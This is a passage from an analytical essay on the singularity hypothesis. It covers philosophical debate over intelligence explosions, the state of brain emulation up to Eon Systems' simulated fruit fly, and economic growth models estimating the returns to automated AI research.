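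Bostrom nevertheless expected AI to arrive first, even if emulation went well. He thought that before researchers could emulate a whole brain, they would probably have learned enough from parts of it to build a "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. This argument requires researchers to understand some of how the brain works before they can copy a whole one. Hanson had assumed the reverse, comparing emulation to porting a program that nobody understands. Bostrom's conclusion looks right so far, but his reason for it has hardly mattered, because AI moved ahead when developers trained large networks on text, a method that owes very little to brain scans.

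Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing system. *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Speed and quality correspond roughly to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity, while the collective form allows for groups such as companies or scientific communities, which Vinge had found awkward. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so which came first might not matter much in the long run.

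Bostrom also argued that machines would eventually overtake biological brains, whichever route first led to superhuman intelligence. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. Machines can also be far larger than a skull, and their owners can copy and edit them. These advantages are real, but an upload would have most of them too, so they count against embryo selection without favoring AI over emulation. Embryo selection could also set off a singularity even if machines later overtook the people it produced. If those people built the first superhuman machine because selection had made them unusually gifted, one could reasonably say that the selection was the trigger.

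### More of what?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a machine's intelligence can keep increasing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the shared part as a general factor, *g*. But this correlation need not hold among machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, another of the commentators, argued that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in whatever it captured would still matter.

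He had already given a better answer in the original paper, where he restated the argument without referring to intelligence. This version needs a self-improving capacity, G, meaning that a system with more G can make systems with still more. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that rises whenever G rises far enough. For instance, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and better programmers build better programmers in turn, then programming skill grows explosively and scientific reasoning improves with it.

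This answers the complaint that intelligence is not one thing, but someone must then show that each other ability rises along with the self-improving one. Chalmers thought this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and he left open how far such correlations extend. An explosion might be lopsided, producing machines that write software far better than people do but are no better at running a hospital.

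Under the restatement, the trigger also need not be superhuman AI, which by definition outperforms people at nearly everything. Chalmers observed that in principle a system well below the human level overall could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself, though he knew of no clear example.

The phrase "ten times more intelligent" is still a problem, because whether gains in intelligence are shrinking or growing can depend on the units. Chalmers conceded that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. But he thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop near the upper limit of possible minds, and that judgment doesn't depend on any scale.

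A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since teachers also train teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the brain's capacity sets a limit anyway. The brain's limit may not apply to machines, since their designers can enlarge them. But the first reason, which is the doubt about proportionality, applies to machines too.

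### Thorstad's case

A decade after Chalmers complained that nobody had examined the proportionality thesis, the philosopher David Thorstad did. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He attacked only what comes next, the claim that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until it left people orders of magnitude behind. (In his working paper of November 2022 he called the growth assumptions "implausible"; in the published version they are "undersupported".)

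He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026, but the population this year is a little over eight billion.

Part of Thorstad's case is that good ideas become harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to keep adding people and money. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

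But the chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period, while the research effort needed to sustain this rose only eighteenfold. Human engineers supplied that effort, so it didn't grow automatically as the chips improved. If the chips had been doing the research, they could have kept up as long as their contribution grew with about the fifth root of their transistor count. Whether diminishing returns stop a feedback loop or only slow it depends on how fast the supply of research grows, and Thorstad's examples all come from fields where people did the research.

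Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, much as Caplan did against Hanson. He points to physical limits too, since engineers can't shrink transistors much below the size of a few atoms. This part of his case is probably the hardest to answer, at least for the first few years of an intelligence explosion.

His last reason is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

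Whether progress looks linear or exponential again depends on the units. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, and by design each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Thorstad is right that a chart of transistors can't establish an intelligence explosion, but linear growth in Elo ratings doesn't rule one out.

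His case against the two philosophers is stronger. Chalmers's remark about Turing covers only the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and doesn't show whether returns diminish over dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

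Bostrom argued for rapid growth by treating a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty, which he called recalcitrance. To get an explosion, he supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as they get better. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. He accepts some of Bostrom's other suggestions, such as faster hardware and larger stores of training data, as ordinary progress that doesn't add up to an explosion. He thinks the suggestion that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence just restates the original hope.

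Thorstad, however, requires faster growth than Chalmers did. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and he says most authors mean something much faster. Twenty years would be fast enough for Chalmers, whose "soon after" means within decades. The criticism is stronger against Bostrom, who expects a takeoff lasting between minutes and years.

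### Copies of Ava

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought give the fullest reply in *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft they shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, with evidence from machine learning and a model of when rapid growth would occur.

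By default, their model assumes that doubling the available computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter on the forum objected that identical systems share the same training and blind spots, so running five of them doesn't make a research idea five times as good. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a talented engineer called Ava and a machine that duplicates her. A company that hires more engineers must accept less and less able ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the first, and the copies can retrain in different subjects. The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would produce groupthink.

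Both are probably right, at different scales. Many research tasks are separate enough for copies to divide among themselves, but variety matters more when nobody knows which approach will work. The same question applies to Hanson's economy, in which copies of a thousand people do most of the work.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' capabilities enough to matter for safety. Thorstad was still arguing his side in October 2025, when he recorded the interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* for Into AI Safety.

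### The steps still standing

Chalmers's first two premises withstand this criticism fairly well. Thorstad doesn't contest the first, and the second requires only a modest improvement on a human-level machine. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had objected that no method can be extended without limit, but as Chalmers replied, a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+. Premise 3 is less well supported, because nobody has shown whether returns hold up all the way from a slightly superhuman machine to one as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

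A singularity may not depend on that premise. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers could produce big enough leaps in capability before self-improvement begins. Sandberg had already allowed for this with his steadily rising line. According to the same site, people who work on AI alignment no longer use the word "singularity" much.

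Chalmers had his own fallback in case minds can't get much cleverer than the best humans. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He wrote that it would be many levels beyond us, perhaps not as far as we are beyond a mouse, but at least as far as we are beyond a dog. But this fallback relies entirely on speed and numbers, which uploads would also have. If premise 3 fails, AI loses the advantage that extendible methods gave it, and the case for AI as the trigger depends mostly on it arriving first.

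## Whether uploads could come first: brain emulation from 2008 to 2026

Uploads can set off a singularity only if people learn to copy a brain before they build superhuman AI. In 2008, when the subject was still largely theoretical, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for doing this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since then in four kinds of animal and in humans. One of its five authors, Philip Shiu, has a financial interest in the field. According to the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, he owns shares in Eon Systems, a start-up that announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

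The report adopts the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation of a brain produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. Suppose a developer trains a language model on a woman's diary. The model may imitate her style very well, but if someone asks about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it will probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing.

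### What an emulation needs

Brain emulation first requires a map of the brain's structure, or connectome, and making one destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as fusing two neurons into one.

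The map shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. The most common method is calcium imaging, in which genetically altered neurons glow when they are active. Researchers use some recordings to help set the numbers in a model and can then check the model against others they held back. Observation alone is rarely enough, because many different settings can produce the same activity. To tell these settings apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

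An emulation also needs a model of each neuron. The simplest useful model treats the neuron as a leaky store of charge. Its voltage V follows the equation τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I, where I is the input from other neurons, V₀ is the resting voltage and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the channels in its membrane. Nobody knows how much of this detail matters, or whether an emulation must also include hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

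Finally, the model needs a computer to run on and a body, real or virtual, that feeds it sensations and carries out its commands.

Hanson compared emulating a brain to porting a program, and assumed that people would at least know the programming language, meaning how each kind of part in the brain responds to its neighbours. Those responses have turned out to be much harder to learn than the wiring.

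### Seventeen years of progress

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80 percent, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Upper third of the brain |
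| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or about a millionth | About 100 from one probe |

Mapping has become much cheaper. Adjusted for inflation and including every step from slicing to proofreading, the first worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and these are probably underestimates because mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a full mouse programme to need between $100 million and about a billion dollars. Mapping every neuron for a billion dollars would require a price of $14 per neuron for a mouse brain and about one cent for a human brain.

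Most of the cost is human labour. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each reconstructed neuron. The first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that speed, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Better software should greatly reduce this time, as it already has for flies.

Recording of brain activity has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the speed, but light scattering in brain tissue may limit further progress. It prevents microscopes from seeing single cells below the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mouse brain with microscopes in the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its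 behaviour, and apply those rules to brains they can't fully record, an approach nobody has yet shown to work.

Computers are less of an obstacle. A Japanese team ran a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on a supercomputer, 578 times slower than real time. This showed that a machine could handle a network that large, but the team had no map of anyone's cerebellum, so they wired the model by statistical rules.

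The worm shows how serious the lack of data is. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. Yet one of the best models, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of those neurons and reproduces one zigzag style of movement. Another model, trained on recordings from 284 worms, predicted their neural activity well for about 20 time steps. Extending that to 180 would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. The wiring diagram is also only approximate for any given worm, since up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

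If copying the structure of a worm's nervous system were nearly enough to emulate it, someone should have a convincing simulated worm by now. A fair reply is that hardly anyone has funded a concerted attempt, and that worm neurons are hard to simulate because some of them don't fire in clear pulses.

### The fly model

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Correcting the tracing took 33 person-years, or 19 minutes per neuron. Six years earlier, another team had needed 11 hours for each neuron it traced.

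Shiu, then at Berkeley, and his colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. They used about 127,400 of the neurons and gave them all the same leaky-bucket equation, with the same threshold and rate of leakage. The effect of one neuron on another was:

effect = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × W

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits others, which a machine-learning program had predicted from the microscope images. W has one value for the whole brain and is the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, reached about 80 percent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

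They then used the model to predict what would happen in real flies. They stimulated taste neurons in the model to see which other neurons became active, and silenced some of those to see whether feeding stopped. They did the same for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. To test the predictions, they switched neurons on with light in living flies, silenced others genetically and compared the model's activity with calcium imaging. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were right. The model also led them to discover that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

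This is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, and the best evidence so far that wiring carries a great deal of information about behaviour. But the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant points out that the figure covers only feeding and antennal grooming, and falls to 84 percent without the tests that used light. The score also needs a baseline. If nine out of ten neurons have no effect on feeding when activated, always predicting "no effect" will be right 90 percent of the time.

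### The uploaded fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae when dust builds up on them, then walks on and eats. The next day *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, by the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" and gave it "91% behavior accuracy". That number is the share of correct predictions in Shiu's earlier study. It doesn't measure how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

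The company published a much more careful account two days later. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team joined existing models of the brain, the visual system and the body. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensations from the virtual body to the brain model and movement signals back. Only part of the result comes from a measured brain:

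| Part of the fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and at how many synapses | Measured in one fly's brain |
| Which neurons excite and which inhibit | Predicted from images by software |
| Electrical properties of neurons | Assumed to be the same for all |
| Overall strength of synapses | One number, fitted to the feeding circuit |
| Shape of the body | An X-ray scan of a real fly |
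| Leg movements in walking | A controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Link between brain signals and movements | Chosen by hand for a few neurons |
| Vision | A separate model that hardly affects behaviour |

More than a thousand neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, but Eon uses only a handful. Two of them steer and another sets the forward speed, and the trained controller then moves the six legs to match. The company compares this to knowing the positions of a car's steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. So the brain model may make the fly turn left, but the controller produces the lifelike walk.

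The eating is also less surprising than it looks, because sugar makes the fly extend its mouthparts through MN9, the response Shiu's team used to fit the model. The grooming is more interesting because nobody fitted the model to it, although the model had already reproduced it without a body. Eon's own contribution was to make the fly's movements change what it senses next.

Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington soon showed that a realistic walk proves little. For *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained a small network to translate between them. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons. The trained network had done all the learning. The researchers suggested that random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's, but a reviewer for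 the journal *eLife* complained that they hadn't tried it. Another reviewer noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm.

The experiment undermines the walking as evidence, but not Shiu's predictions about particular neurons, which biologists checked in living flies. Eon Systems concedes that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. By mid-October 2026 the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on it, according to Troitsky Variant. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success.

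Zanichelli and colleagues had already proposed that a minimal emulation should include nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome and a variety of cell types, and should work on the timescale of neural firing. Shiu's model contains about 91 percent of the mapped neurons, which meets the 90 percent threshold in their report but not the 95 percent threshold on the report's website. It also treats all neurons as electrically identical. The fly is at best a borderline case by this definition, which Shiu helped to write. Andregg acknowledged that it also can't form long-term memories.

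Simulations of flies should improve. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that work the legs. Future models can therefore simulate a command's path from the brain to the motor neurons instead of handing the command to a trained controller, although they will still need to model the muscles.

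### Uploads or AI first?

Eon's next target is the mouse, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. A full mouse programme might cost 30 to 300 times the $3.5 million the company raised in December 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI companies, by contrast, spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

More money would help, but much of the work has to happen in sequence. Imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes. A project on that scale that started in 2030 would finish imaging in 2035. Researchers would then have to trace the neurons, work out how they behave and show that the emulated mouse acts like a mouse, before attempting a human brain, which is about 3,000 times as large. Human uploads before the 2040s therefore look very unlikely without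 superhuman help. Superhuman AI might take that long too, but its development doesn't depend on emulating a mouse first.

Better AI would speed up emulation, as tracing software already has, but it would do little to help uploads come first, because the same progress that makes brain maps cheaper also brings superhuman AI closer. Discoveries about the brain may also help AI development, which was Bostrom's reason for expecting AI to come first. Andregg lists finding the algorithms behind natural intelligence among the benefits of his company's work.

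An upload must also earn at least as much as it costs to run before it can trigger Hanson's transition. In 1994 he assumed that running a brain at normal speed would take 10^15 instructions a second. The estimate on the report's website is about 10^19, along with one to three million gigabytes of memory. The largest AI chips that the report considers hold 288 gigabytes each, so a single upload would need between 3,500 and 10,000 of them to store its state. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the upload would cost $7,000 to $20,000 an hour. The contract lawyer in the earlier example earned about $60 an hour. Even if the cost halves every two years, it would take fourteen to seventeen years to fall to what she earned, and by then her copy would have to compete with AI running on the same chips.

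Simpler models of neurons might bring the cost down sooner. An upload also needn't be a perfect copy to be worth hiring. Hanson's "spurs", which last only a working day, might manage without long-term memory. But a brain model with fixed connections might forget the facts of a case within minutes, which would make it little use as a lawyer.

### Could AI deliver uploading?

If superhuman AI comes first, it might develop uploading quickly. It could trace neurons without human proofreaders, design better experiments and write better models. But someone would still have to prepare and image the tissue, and chemicals would still take time to soak through it.

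Imaging a whole human brain would be very hard but may be possible. One promising method swells the tissue with a gel until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. A team has used it to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years for a human brain. A different kind of microscope already collects image points 56 times faster, though not yet in enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with the detail of the first method, 16,000 microscopes would finish in a year. At today's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, which a rich country or a large company could afford.

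The scientific uncertainty could take longer to resolve. The scan destroys the brain, so if the model turns out to need a protein that nobody labelled, nobody can go back to look for it. A careful AI would therefore practise on mice first, and perhaps on monkeys. It would also need to learn how connections change over weeks and months, because small errors in modelling these changes might produce someone who thinks clearly on the first day and becomes confused or deranged later. Checking the model against a real animal would also take weeks or months, because the changes have to happen in the animal first. A year from the first superhuman AI to the first human upload would be very fast, and several years seems more likely.

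Uploads could still come before superhuman AI if governments stopped AI from advancing for decades but allowed brain research to continue. Inspectors would have to permit computers large enough to run an upload, which are also large enough to train powerful AI. Some people might accept such a ban because they expect uploads to be safer than AI, but nobody has shown how to enforce it.

Without a long pause, uploading looks much more like something superhuman AI would make possible than the trigger of a singularity. Cheap AI would remove most of the commercial reason to copy lawyers, but people would still want to escape death. Andregg assumes superhuman AI will arrive and offers uploading as a way for humans to keep up with it, as Moravec did in 1988.

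## How fast each kind of singularity would go

The speed of a singularity depends mostly on what its trigger does to research. If better technology can do more of the work of inventing the next technology, progress feeds on itself, and a simple growth model shows what happens then:

dA/dt = c × L^a × A^(1−b)

A is capability, meaning whatever the research improves, such as the efficiency of AI software. The left-hand side is how fast A is rising. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but a is probably lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

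Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × L^a × A^(−b). If L stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. With b = 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount of capability every year, as in Sandberg's steadily rising line.

If AI does the research, better software lets the same computers do more of it, so the simplest assumption is that L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), which rises with A if a/b is greater than 1 and falls if a/b is less than 1. Economists call a/b the returns to research, meaning the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

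As an example, take b = 1 and suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before:

| Doubling | a = 2 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 3 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth | 17 hours | 42 months |
| All ten together | Just under 24 months | About 20 years |

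With a = 2, the series 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months, at which point capability becomes infinite. That value of a is unrealistically high, but it keeps the numbers round. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the returns are still 2, but each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last and the series adds up to 41 months. So a/b determines whether growth speeds up, and a − b determines how sharply.

Ten doublings make a thousandfold increase. Even the slower process gets there in about twenty years. (A thousandfold gain in the efficiency of software is not a thousandfold gain in intelligence, whatever that would be.)

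### Why nothing becomes infinite

In the faster example, the twentieth doubling would take one minute. Nobody, however clever, could design, train and test a better AI in a minute. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training a leading model takes about three months. If every doubling required a new training run of that length, the doublings would take 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. Capability would then grow sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

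Training runs could get shorter as training becomes more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a 30-fold efficiency gain, which developers could split between training three times faster and making the system ten times larger. Training time would therefore probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

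But a and b also won't stay constant forever, because the returns to research fall toward zero near a physical limit. Forethought guesses that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient before this happens. That allows about forty doublings, so growth could still be explosive, though not infinite. Sandberg, quoted in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, listed seven things that might limit the pace earlier, including investment, experiments and the time signals take to travel at the speed of light.

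### Three loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, improving chip technology, and building more chips. The last would require robots to do everything from mining raw materials to running the factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | A trillionfold |
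| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 percent when software and chip technology work together, and to 90 percent with all three. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

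The software loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to sustain itself, because easy improvements may run out. Factories take longer to expand, but twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the returns are already about 1 before the robots improve their own design.

Forethought describes three scenarios. In the gradual one, software and chip technology don't accelerate, and progress begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024. It speeds up only when machines build the factories too, and capability eventually doubles every few months or faster. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly until the other feedback loops catch up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

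The rest of the economy could also help bring about a singularity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research in many sectors, where an advance in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

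### Are the returns above 1?

If capability and research effort have both grown steadily, a/b is the growth rate of capability divided by that of effort. Forethought applied this to algorithms in general. Algorithms for problems with large datasets had typically become 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates had grown by about 7 percent a year. That gives an a/b of 4, though Forethought had little confidence in the figure.

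Forethought collected more careful estimates of returns in particular fields, made by the research group Epoch AI. These were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. The figure for image recognition could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought judged that AI software as a whole might have returns of 1 to 4, because these estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after training.

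Researchers made all these gains while they were getting far more computing power for experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, progress may be much slower than past gains suggest. Forethought lowered its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how much this could matter. Using figures from OpenAI and data on language models since late 2022, they assume that each year training efficiency roughly tripled, spending on computing grew 3.7-fold and staff grew 2.3-fold. They give computing about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and people one-third, which puts the returns just under 1. If AI multiplies only the people's third, the returns fall to about 0.3. The same correction brings all their other estimates below 1.

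They don't regard this as settled. The measure of effort leaves out ideas that companies borrow from universities, and progress in AI software may not have been steady. Software improvements also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some ideas may have benefits or faults that appear only at full size.

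The speed then depends on how well research work can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from the same kind of data. In their main model, researchers and computing power were good substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest AI models, researchers and computing power were almost useless without each other.

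The choice of formula makes a huge difference. Suppose AI increases the amount of thinking a millionfold while everything else stays the same:

- Ho and Whitfill's weights make effective research effort 100 times as large, since 1,000,000^(1/3) = 100.
- For research in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give thinking a weight of about 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. Effort then rises about 16,000-fold. They note that thinking and paid labour are not the same thing.
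- Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which even unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress only about 30 times.

Even at the last figure, 30 times today's pace, a year of software progress would take twelve days. A ceiling of this kind could stop the acceleration and still allow a great upheaval.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures two kinds of progress: how efficiently AI does the research tasks it can already do, and how many of the tasks it can do at all. The paper rejects treating research effort as a number of equally useful researchers, since that would mean enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research.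 The same chips have to cover more work if AI only learns new tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress.

Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, though the efficiency value could plausibly be between 0.45 and 2.52. Both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so that figure accounts for only some of the obstacles.

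In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate since AI coding agents arrived is 9 percent per point, though it seems to be rising. Two of them wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that they had no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

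The returns thus seem to be around 1, but nobody knows whether they are above or below it. Close to 1, the difference is less dramatic than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. Forethought guesses that full automation might initially cut the time software takes to double from six months to one or two. Starting from a doubling time of one month, with a = 1, a thousandfold improvement takes about eight months if returns are 1.07 and about two years if they are 0.8. Growth accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, but even two years would leave governments very little time to react. The number of AI researchers on the first day may matter as much as whether the returns exceed 1.

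### Late software on cheap hardware

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what determines that number. They started from a common argument that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and that human-level AI would follow within another twenty years, before 2060. Critics usually replied that people could have powerful hardware and still not know how to write the software.

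Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why this reply should worry people more. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it. They can't run many copies, so further growth has to wait for better chips. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing idea. By the time they find it, they can run many copies of the AI, or make it much larger or faster. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang".

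If the price of computing power halves every two years and the software for AI arrives twenty years after the hardware is ready, a budget that would have run one AI at the start of that period will run 1,024 at the end. People who are pessimistic about software should therefore expect a late singularity to be abrupt. Sandberg thought it hard to argue for one that was both late and smooth.

The argument fits AI less neatly than it did in 2010. Developers now train models on the most powerful computers they can afford, so the hardware is already in use. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, this should make the change more gradual. But training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it. According to Forethought, the computers that train a leading model could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Hardware can therefore limit when AI arrives and still leave plenty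 of spare capacity once it arrives.

The start could be slower because the first AI to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what a person does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They would catch up as they became more efficient, but the slower start might give people a little more time.

The speed of an upload singularity depends even more on the order in which the technologies arrive. In the growth model, L would be the number of uploads multiplied by their speed, and both depend on hardware. Scanning determines when the first upload arrives but doesn't limit the number of uploads, since one successful scan can supply any number of copies.

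If running one upload cost $10,000 an hour, roughly the middle of current estimates, $10 billion a year would keep only 114 running around the clock, which would add almost nothing to the world's research effort. If the price halved every two years, the same money would run about 117,000 uploads after twenty years. If a brain were scanned today, that growth would be spread over the twenty years and visible to everyone, but if the scan came in 2046, all 117,000 could start work in the first year, at about $10 an hour each.

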